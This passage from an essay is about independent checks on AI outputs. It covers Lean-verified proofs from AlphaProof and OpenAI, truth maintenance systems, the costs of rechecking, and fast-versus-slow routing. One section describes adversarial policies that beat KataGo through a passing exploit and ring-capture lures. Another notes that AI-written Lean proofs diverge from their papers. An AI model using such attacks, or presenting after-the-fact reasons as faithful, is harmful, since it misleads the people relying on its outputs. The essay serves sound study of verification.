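Correct multiplication never confirms a wrong pair of factors, so ε is 0 and a confirmed pair is correct with probability 1, even if the module is right only once in a thousand attempts. The module's reliability then affects only the number of attempts needed, which would average 1,000.

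If the checker can make mistakes, the module's reliability matters again. Suppose one in a thousand of the module's answers is correct (r). If the checker accepts one in a million wrong answers (ε), an answer it accepts has a 99.9% probability of being correct. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, that probability is only 9%. The checker's error rate can also rise if the module learns from the checker's decisions, because training then rewards any wrong answer the checker accepts.

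Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors but not that they are prime, which takes a few more divisions to check. If the module had returned "no factors", multiplication could not have checked the verdict, because there would have been nothing to multiply.

Short proofs can be checked in much the same way. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Suppose a module proposes rewriting the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader can multiply this out to confirm that it equals the original, then note that a square is never negative and that x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. This completes the proof, wherever the factors came from. If the module had proposed (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, setting x to 0 would have exposed the mistake, because the proposed product equals −1 there and the original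 expression equals 1.

### AlphaProof and Lean's kernel

A person who checks a long proof may skip a step or see what she expects to see. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing the proof in a formal language that a program can check, such as Lean. A finished Lean proof is a data structure that contains every step from the axioms to the conclusion. People usually build it with tactics, small programs that each carry out one move in the argument. A tactic can be complicated or even faulty without doing harm, because a separate part of Lean, the kernel, checks the finished proof.

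Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with a network and a tree search like those in AlphaGo Zero. According to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, it works as follows:

1. The program receives a statement in Lean, for example that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. Lean prints the current state of the proof, meaning the hypotheses and the goals that remain.
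2. The network, which has 3 billion adjustable numbers, takes this printout and returns several tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. In the example, a useful tactic introduces p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1.
3. Lean runs each tactic. The search discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and adds the rest to its tree as branches.
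4. The search chooses a branch to extend. It favours states that seem close to a proof, and tactics to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proof, the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest.
5. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof. The standard version of Lean then checks the complete file again, and a further command confirms that the proof relies on only three widely accepted axioms.

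The search converts the estimate in step 2 into a score Q = γ<sup>T − 1</sup>, where T is the estimated number of remaining steps and γ is a discount factor below 1. A state that seems one step from a proof scores 1, and more distant states score less. If the estimate is wrong, the search spends time on the wrong branches. If a proposed tactic is bad, Lean rejects it or it doesn't lead to a proof. Neither mistake can make Lean accept a false statement if its kernel and the axioms are sound.

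Like the Go network, AlphaProof's network learns from the results of its own searches, but it learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified. A language model produced the training problems by translating about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this mattered little for training because the program could still try to prove or disprove them.

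Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems from high-school competitions, past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry), and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They measured computing time in hours or days on one TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. In the two largest runs, AlphaProof also practised on variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, that a language model had written.

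| Average computing time per problem | High-school competitions | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with practice | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with practice | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold.

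Some of these problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. For those, the team had a language model guess hundreds of answers without having to justify them. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then looked for full proofs of the rest. Readers can accept a proved answer without trusting the opaque model that guessed it.

In this arrangement, a weak module leaves problems unsolved but does not produce false theorems. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Both of the 2024 problems it failed to solve were in combinatorics.

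### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 2026, AI companies were using Lean to check research mathematics. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

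This time, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

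When a result has no Lean proof, a reader has to rely on expert review or on the model's track record. An earlier test of a different model gives some idea of that record. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that call for complete arguments in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct. But according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts had found an error in another attempt that OpenAI had been confident about.

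Experts cannot quickly review hundreds of manuscripts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. That would help others judge the model's record, because a list of selected successes does not show how often the model fails.

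### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wants to know whether a − b can be negative, but declares a and b as natural numbers, can get a valid proof that it cannot, because the statement uses Lean's natural-number subtraction instead of ordinary subtraction.

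Translating statements into Lean correctly is hard. When Hubert and colleagues gave their translation program 50 representative Olympiad problems, it translated 60% of them correctly on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Human experts therefore wrote the Lean statements for the 2024 competition and the test sets. A person can usually read a statement much faster than its proof, so checking only the translation takes less work than checking everything, but the checker must still understand both the mathematics and Lean.

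A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

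When Bastounis and his colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code, they found that the two did not match. One lemma in the paper states, in simplified notation, that

‖N<sup>−1</sup>F‖<sub>m</sub> ≤ C<sub>m</sub>‖F‖<sub>m+4</sub>.

This means controlling the first m derivatives of one function requires the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method.

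Bastounis and colleagues explain how Lean can accept a "translation" of an argument that is wrong. The AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the revised version proves the theorem. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument. When the researchers gave a chatbot the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors.

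They do not claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the code does contain a solution, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on it, provided that the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper still needs to check that lemma.

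Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their result is about all possible texts, so it does not prevent experts from comparing one paper with one Lean file, although the three found such comparisons delicate and very time-consuming.

If a company withholds a proof, outsiders have only the verdict and cannot check the steps. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

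### Why more search did not save KataGo

In Go, no short calculation can confirm that a move wins. A proof would need an answer to every possible reply, and then to every reply after that. With 200 legal moves per turn, covering the opponent's next 20 moves would require examining about 10<sup>46</sup> lines of play. Programs such as KataGo therefore check their network's proposed moves with a limited search, which uses the same network to choose which moves to try and to score the positions it reaches. The rules alone determine the score only when a line of play reaches the end of the game.

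Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the weaknesses this leaves. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's internal settings. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. Training the program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

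The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo had trained under rules that give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones on the board, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker passed in turn and won. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker never won this way again.

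It then learned a different attack, in which it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and surrounded the ring until it could capture the whole group with one move. A player who recognised the danger in time would have defended the ring, so the network must have rated those stones as much safer than they were. Apart from this attack, the attacker played badly and lost even to amateurs.

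Human experts learned to carry out the attack themselves. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so a second program's agreement with KataGo would be weak evidence that a ring was safe.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved networks against new versions of the ring attack. The table combines both sets of results. A visit is roughly one simulation in the search.

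| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in 2022 | Passing | No search | 99.9% |
| Same, with the rule about passing | Ring | No search | 100% |
| Same, with the rule about passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Strongest in 2022, without the rule | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

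With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but even with about 2,400 times as many visits, it lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

As a simplified example, suppose the network gives KataGo a 95% chance of winning in every position before the capture. If 41 of 4,096 simulations reach the capture and score 0, the average falls only to about 94%. A real search returns more often to a strong reply once it has found one, so the average would continue to fall. But the search has to find the capture first, and it will rarely try the moves that lead to it if the network gives them a low probability.

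Training on earlier attacks lowered the attacker's success rate but did not remove the weakness, since the attacker could learn to use rings of a new shape. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that a human can easily handle these shapes correctly. The rule about passing worked better because it overrides the network whenever a pass could still matter. A similar rule for rings would have to determine when a large group is in danger, which is the judgement the network gets wrong.

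### Independent and dependent checks

AlphaProof and KataGo have similar designs but use their networks differently. AlphaProof's network helps guide the search, and the kernel checks whether the result is a proof. In KataGo, the network's scores help guide the search and also determine which move the program plays.

Suppose an engineer replaced each network's output with random numbers. AlphaProof would prove almost nothing, but any proof it did find would be valid. KataGo would still choose a move and estimate its chance of winning, but the move and the estimate would be nearly worthless.

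An independent check requires us to trust the checker instead of the module. A check that calls the module again inherits the module's errors, but it can still be useful. For example, search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger, even though the search relied on the same network throughout. Search can correct a mistake that the network makes in one position but not in the positions that follow. It is much worse at correcting a mistake that the network repeats throughout a line of play.

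Many checks are only partly independent of what they check. Suppose a company asks a language model for a program that deletes accounts after a year without activity, and the model misreads this as a year after the account was opened. If the same model also writes the tests, it may repeat the misreading there. The computer will run the tests correctly, and the program will pass and then delete the accounts of active customers. Tests by someone who read the request separately would probably reveal the mistake. A model that writes both a Lean statement and its proof can fail in the same way, because the kernel checks the proof independently but can't check the statement against the original question. A module that only grades its own answers provides no independent check at all, as when Roxanne tested her gauge by reading it.

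### Verdicts with no cheap check

The outcome of a forecast provides an independent check, but usually too late to help with the decision. If a module gives a 70% chance that a bridge will need major repairs within ten years, the owner has to set the budget before the outcome is known. The outcome will also be weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because a 70% forecast allows for either result. A hundred such forecasts about unrelated bridges would be more informative, but the share that came true would still have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100)), which is too large to reliably distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 65%.

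The owner can still check whether the module's forecasts are consistent. If the module gives a 70% chance of repairs within ten years and an 80% chance within five, at least one of the figures must be wrong. This check takes little effort and does not rely on the module's judgement about bridges. But it can only expose contradictions, and a module could return consistent forecasts that were all far too high.

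Judgements of taste may never get a decisive check. Hubert and colleagues describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste, interest or beauty as an open research question. Techno-Science makes the related point, about OpenAI's manuscripts, that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important. Specialists can search the literature for earlier versions of a result. Its importance may become clearer if other mathematicians use it, but this can take decades, and fashion also affects what they work on.

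For now, readers of the manuscripts mostly have other people's impressions to go on. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them, whereas Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Infobae also reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had posed them. If they are right, some of the manuscripts depend on the model's verdict about which questions are worth answering, which the kernel cannot check.

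## When to work a justification out again

Even a conclusion checked step by step can become wrong later if one of its premises changes. Suppose a hospital chose a patient's drug because of an allergy noted in his file, and the note turns out to belong to somebody else. The hospital should reconsider the drug but need not reconsider the diagnosis. To redo only the work the mistake affects, it has to know which conclusions depended on the note.

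### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In the 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a program that records the justifications for beliefs. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes how these records let a system update its beliefs piece by piece when it retracts a hypothesis, and find exactly which assumptions support any belief. A separate reasoner draws the inferences and reports each one to the program.

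*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified formal version. The system stores *nodes*, which usually stand for beliefs, and *reasons* of the form (I, O, c). If the system holds every node in the list I and none in the list O, it must also hold the conclusion c. A premise has a reason in which both lists are empty. Nodes that the system currently holds are "in", and all others are "out".

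The hospital's beliefs about its patient, an adult, might look like this:

| Belief | Reason | After the hospital withdraws the note |
|---|---|---|
| A. He is allergic to penicillin. | ({}, {}, A), a premise from his file | Out |
| B. His infection is bacterial. | ({}, {}, B), a premise from the laboratory | In |
| C. He must not have amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. | ({A}, {}, C) | Out |
| D. He needs an antibiotic. | ({B}, {}, D) | In |
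| E. He should have doxycycline, which is not a penicillin. | ({C, D}, {}, E) | Out |

When the hospital deletes the reason for A, the system proceeds as follows:

1. A has no other reason, so it goes out.
2. The system looks for reasons that list A and finds the one for C. C has no other reason either, so it goes out too.
3. The reason for E lists C, so E goes out.
4. No chain of reasons leads from A to B or D, so both stay in.

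E being out means only that the system no longer has a reason to recommend doxycycline. The drug may still be the right one, and the physician may choose it again on other grounds. If the patient had also told a nurse about an allergic reaction, A would have had a second reason, and all five beliefs would have stayed in.

A belief also needs a non-circular argument. Suppose a clerk saw "no amoxicillin" on the chart and inferred that the patient was allergic to penicillin, which adds the reason ({C}, {}, A). A and C now support each other. Without the rule against circles, they could keep each other in after the hospital withdrew the note. Doyle's system requires a finite chain from the premises to every belief, so both go out.

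The list O lets the system make assumptions. The physician might recommend doxycycline to a woman unless she is pregnant, and the system would put "she is pregnant" in the list O of the reason for this recommendation. If a test later shows that she is pregnant, the system withdraws the recommendation at once. Soar, by contrast, ignores such conditions by default when it builds a chunk, although its temporary justifications work much like Doyle's reasons.

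Assumptions also help to resolve conflicts. Suppose the system assumes that the laboratory labelled a blood sample correctly unless someone reports a mix-up, and the result then contradicts everything else in the file. A second component traces the contradiction back to the assumption about the label and adds a reason to believe that there was a mix-up. This component never gives up a premise, so a contradiction that follows from premises alone remains. The reasoner must also mark which nodes are contradictions, because the system has no information about what any node means. For this reason, Doyle objects to the common claim that such systems keep beliefs consistent.

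### Harman's case against keeping records

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people neither keep nor need records like these. His book *Change in View* (1986) contrasts two theories of belief revision. Under the *foundations theory*, people must keep track of their original justifications and abandon any belief that no longer has an adequate one. Doyle's system is the usual example of this theory in a machine. Under the *coherence theory*, as Richard Feldman summarises it in a 1989 review of the book, people should abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

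Harman objects that the foundations theory would make people give up most of what they believe. Someone who knows that the local pharmacy closes at six probably cannot remember whether she read it on the door or heard it from a neighbour, and she should not have tried to remember. Harman's principle of *clutter avoidance* is that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. But the foundations theory would require them to store "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" (Harman, quoted in Millgram, 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*), along with the intermediate steps.

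Several of Harman's other principles also aim to save effort. People should add a new belief only if they are interested in whether it is true. They should keep changes to their beliefs small, measured by the number of explicit beliefs added and dropped. They should not give up a belief that they could immediately and rationally take up again. Harman (1984) even allows people to live with a contradiction for a while and keep it isolated, if they have no time to find out which of their beliefs is to blame.

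Experiments support Harman's description of people. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the experimenters told them this, students who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than those who had received low ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* connects such results with the fact that people often lose track of which beliefs support which, as Harman did. But the students may instead have invented explanations for their scores, such as a good sense of other people's feelings, and kept believing them after learning the scores were meaningless.

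Doyle accepts that his system is a poor model of human memory, but replies that he never meant it to be a good one. He adds that people might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if they do better with its help. He also shows that his notation can express Harman's principle. For each belief A, the programmer adds the reason ({}, {"someone has directly challenged A"}, A), and the system keeps A until someone directly challenges it.

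The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes a lot of effort and brings little benefit, because people do not often have to withdraw a justification. He proposed instead to rank beliefs by how reluctant a person would be to give them up. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then has to give up the belief about the rain. The ranking determines whether they also give up the belief about the hat, so in this case it contains the information that rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat.

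Doyle answers that Gärdenfors gives no figures, and that reasons may take less computation than rankings. If no reason has a list O, updating takes at worst a time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much less. If some do, it can take exponential time. Using a ranking can also take exponential time, even if the ranking never changes. But it would have to change whenever the reasons did, so keeping it up to date would probably take at least as much computation as updating the reasons. The best available definition of a reason in terms of rankings also fails when a belief has two independent supports of equal strength. Giving up either one leaves the belief in place, so neither counts as a reason for it under the definition. In *Belief Revision*, the philosophers John Pollock and Anthony Gillies similarly argue that an account of how beliefs change must consider the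 arguments that support them.

Millgram distinguishes tasks that are hard in practice, which a bigger computer could do, from tasks that are hard in principle, which no realistic increase in computing power would make feasible. Remembering reasons is hard in practice for people but easy for a computer. Harman's theory requires people to judge how well their beliefs support one another overall. He never defined this precisely, but on one plausible reading it includes a calculation that computer scientists believe is hard in principle. Millgram also suggests that arguments of this form often address a question that makes sense for someone designing the hardware but not for someone who is the hardware. People cannot choose what kind of memory they have, but a programmer can decide whether a system will store its reasons, and Harman's argument gives her no reason not to store them if storage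 is plentiful.

### Whether a belief outlives its evidence

Even if people are right not to store their reasons, it is unclear what justifies the beliefs they keep. A strict foundations theorist would say that a belief is no longer justified once the person forgets the evidence for it. Harman would say that it stays justified until the person has a special reason to doubt it.

Feldman points out that this choice leaves out a third possibility. People often acquire a new justification after losing the first. Writing in 1989, he no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected this one. That information justified the belief, although it had played no part in forming it. Suppose instead that he believes it will be sunny on Sunday, when his family has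 planned a picnic. He cannot remember any forecast, and he has no evidence that his beliefs about next Sunday's weather are usually right. Feldman thinks this belief is unjustified, while Harman's principle seems to permit it.

In 1999, Alvin Goldman used forgotten evidence to argue for reliabilism, his view that a belief's justification depends on the process behind it. In his example, Sally read in the science pages of a newspaper that broccoli is good for people, and she has since forgotten where she read it. She still seems justified in believing it. If she had read the same claim in a sensational tabloid and forgotten that, she would have the same belief and the same general confidence in her memory, yet Goldman thinks she would not be justified. It is hard to see how the two cases differ on Feldman's account, because nothing Sally can now recall distinguishes them.

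I find no need to choose between these accounts to decide what a system should do with its stored conclusions.

A system can measure how often its stored conclusions turn out to be right, which gives it Feldman's kind of justification for relying on a typical conclusion. If it also stores each conclusion's source, it can distinguish conclusions based on Sally's newspaper from those based on her tabloid. But an average success rate does not show which conclusions have just lost a premise.

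### The cost of rechecking

Working out a justification again, or recomputation, is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that a premise of the stored conclusion has changed, f the chance that the verdict would flip if one had, L the loss from acting on a wrong verdict, and c the cost of recomputing. The system should recompute if

p × f × L > c.

Suppose a system holds 100 conclusions and learns that one premise has changed. Three conclusions depend on that premise, and each has a 40% chance of flipping. Measured on the same scale, the harm from a wrong verdict is 1,000 and the effort of a recomputation is 5.

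With dependency records, the system can identify the three affected conclusions. For each of them p is 1, so the expected loss from leaving it alone is 400, far more than the 5 for a recheck. For the other 97, p is 0, so the system rechecks only three conclusions, for a total of 15.

Without records, the system knows at most that about three in a hundred conclusions are affected, so p is 0.03 for each. The expected loss from not rechecking one is 0.03 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 12, which is still more than the 5 needed to recheck it. The system should therefore recheck all 100, for a total of 500. If it rechecks none, the expected loss is 3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,200.

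These totals assume that recomputation always gives the right answer. The last column of the table shows what happens if it gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and the system adopts every answer.

| Policy | Cost of rechecking | Total expected cost | Total if 1% of rechecks go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, recheck 3 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Records that omit one of the 3, recheck 2 | 10 | 410 | 430 |
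| No records, recheck all 100 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Recheck nothing | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A single missing entry in the records removes most of their advantage, because the system does not recheck the third conclusion and gives no sign that it is in doubt. A small error rate in the recomputation makes rechecking everything worse than rechecking nothing, because the system replaces about one sound conclusion in a hundred with a mistake. If e is this error rate, the rule becomes (pf − e) × L > c. An error rate of 1% hardly matters with records, where pf is 0.4 for the affected conclusions, but it cancels nearly all of the benefit without them, where pf is 0.012.

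On the same figures, Gärdenfors would be right if a premise were unlikely enough to change. Suppose storing the reasons for each conclusion takes 2 units of work, or 200 in all. The records save 485 units when a premise changes, so they are worth keeping if the chance of such a change while the conclusions are in use is more than about 41%. If the chance is only one in ten, the system does better without records.

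Premises often change without anyone announcing it. In the example, recomputation becomes worthwhile when p exceeds 5 / (0.4 × 1,000), or 1.25%. If a conclusion's premises have a 5% chance of changing in any year, p passes that level after about three months. So even a system that cannot observe its premises can schedule a review of each conclusion, and it should review conclusions with higher stakes sooner.

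An intuition module makes it harder to record what a conclusion depends on. If a physician's first impression suggested doxycycline, the hospital cannot tell whether the allergy note influenced her. The hospital could list everything she had seen as a premise of her verdict, but then a correction to the patient's address would also put the verdict in doubt. If all 100 conclusions in the example came from a module that had received the changed premise, listing every input would mark all 100 for rechecking and save no work.

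### Changing one fact in a language model

A language model has no dependency records for what it learned in training. Researchers can still change a single fact by adjusting some of the model's internal numbers, so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Other answers should then change too, such as which country the tower is in. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

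In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test from about 5,000 edits. In one example, an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, which should also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes. Writing the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model, gave the best results.

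*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require several facts in a row. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. With the two strongest editing methods, the language model GPT-J gave the edited fact more than 90% of the time, but it answered fewer than 10% of the multi-step questions correctly when it had to answer directly. The researchers got better results by leaving the model unchanged and keeping the edits in a separate list. The model split each question into smaller ones and compared each intermediate answer with the list before going on.

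These models are small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones. But the two approaches that worked best resemble recomputation, because the new fact is an explicit premise when the model answers, and the model derives the consequence from it. Editing the model's internal numbers changes one answer but leaves other stored answers as they were, including any the model learned separately from texts written before the change.

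### Choosing between a fast and a slow answer

A system can apply the same reasoning to a new question when its fast module has just proposed an answer. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, John Pollock calls such modules "Q&I modules", for "quick and inflexible". He describes them as black boxes whose output is the only part people can observe in themselves, and holds that explicit reasoning should override them when the two conflict. That advice does not hold for a long argument with many chances of error. The system also has to decide first whether to reason explicitly at all.

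SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, gives this decision to a separate component. Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of its designers, explains the procedure in an interview with Brodsky, in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*:

1. A fast solver, such as a language model, always answers first.
2. A "metacognition" module assesses the answer. If the answer is plausible and the stakes are low, the system returns it.
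3. Otherwise the module can send the answer back with feedback, and the fast solver tries again.
4. If the result is still not good enough, the module passes the problem to a slow solver, which often works through explicit rules.

Rossi says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough, which avoids running the slow solver. The article, which IBM published about its own research, contains no measurements to support this. The design matches the rule for recomputation because its metacognition module takes into account both how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter. It also records which solver produced each answer, so an auditor can later find all the answers from a faulty one.

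How much such a controller helps depends on how well it detects the fast solver's mistakes. Suppose the fast solver gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the slow solver is right 98% of the time, and the system can send the slow solver only 200 questions. If those 200 include 70 of the mistakes, about 34 wrong answers remain, 30 that the controller missed and 4 from the slow solver. If the controller chose at random, it would catch only about 20 of the mistakes, and about 84 wrong answers would remain. A controller that relied on the fast solver's stated confidence could land anywhere between these two results, because language models' confidence tracks their accuracy unevenly.

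Developers have also trained models to make the choice themselves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, let a model either write out its reasoning or go straight to the solution. In training, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and skipping the reasoning earned a small bonus δ. The model therefore gains from reasoning only when

P(right with reasoning) − P(right without) > δ.

With a bonus of 0.05, the model should skip the reasoning if reasoning would raise its chance of being right from 92% to 95%, but not if reasoning would raise that chance from 60% to 90%. On three sets of mathematics problems, the method shortened a small model's responses by 53% on average, and accuracy rose slightly.

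This is the rule for recomputation with δ in place of c / L. Because δ is the same for every question, the training treats every mistake as equally serious. That does no harm in a set of mathematics problems, but a model trained this way would spend no more computation on the dose of a heart drug than on an equally difficult question about a crossword. Another part of the system has to supply the stakes, as SOFAI's metacognition module is supposed to do.

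Commercial systems have combined automatic choice with settings for the user. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each question to either a fast model or one that reasons at length, based partly on the question's complexity and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI trained the router partly on cases in which users had switched models manually. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic let the model decide when longer reasoning would help, while developers could set the general level of effort.

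A trained router or a trained habit of skipping steps is also an intuition module, one that judges when an answer is good enough. Its mistakes, like the infections the nurse missed, stay hidden unless someone runs the slow procedure on a random sample of the questions whose answers it accepted.

### A new justification for an old belief

Working a justification out again does not always recover the original one. A physician may have learned as a student not to give tetracycline to young children, and believed it because she trusted her teacher. When she works out the reason years later from the way the drug binds to growing bone, her new justification differs from the one that first convinced her.

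The argument can still justify her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes having a justification for a proposition from believing the proposition *on the basis of* that justification. The physician had a justification as soon as she knew the relevant facts about bone. She believes on the basis of it if the argument now supports her belief, regardless of what happened in medical school. Leite, in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, explains that having a justification is not enough because a person can have good evidence, miss its relevance entirely, and believe the right thing out of wishful thinking.

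One way to tell whether a belief rests on the new argument is to ask what would happen if the argument failed. Suppose researchers found that the drug does not bind to bone. If the physician then reconsidered the rule, her belief depended at least partly on the argument. If she kept following the rule as before, her belief still rested on the old habit. In Doyle's system, the programmer makes the change explicitly by adding a reason that lists the facts about bone and deleting the one that lists the teacher. The conclusion will then go out if those facts do.

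The new argument is also a better test of the stored answer if it could have contradicted it. Someone who already knows the stored answer may keep looking until she finds an argument that supports it. If she could have found an equally convincing argument for the opposite answer, the one she found is no evidence that the stored answer is right. She can avoid this problem by working from the current premises without looking at the stored answer, then comparing the two results, much as a programmer tests a chunk in Soar by preventing it from firing.

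Even then, a different result does not prove that the stored answer was wrong. Suppose a physician is choosing between two equally good drugs, and her only reason for prescribing either one is that she is not prescribing the other. Doyle's system allows either choice and tries to keep the one closest to what it already held. A reasoner that starts afresh might choose the other drug, although no premise has changed and neither choice is wrong.

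## Reasons given after the fact

A rationalisation is an argument that someone produces to fit a verdict already reached and presents as its cause. Suppose a physician learned from a teacher that young children should not take tetracycline, and worked out the reason years later. She would be rationalising if she said that this reason led her to adopt the rule, but not if she said that she had now found a reason for a rule she already followed.

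The argument about growing bone justifies the rule in both cases, and only the claim about where the rule came from is false. But a colleague who believes that claim may conclude that the physician generally reasons from mechanisms, and so trust her about a drug whose mechanism she has never considered. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the verdict. A justification openly presented as recomputed makes no claim about what produced the verdict, so it cannot be unfaithful in this sense.

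### Refuting the argument

One way to test for a rationalisation is to refute the argument and see whether the verdict changes. In his post *Limits to Legibility*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit writes that people with good insight into their own thinking sometimes notice that they reached a conclusion mainly by intuition and composed a plausible argument for it afterwards. If somebody refutes the argument, they keep the conclusion.

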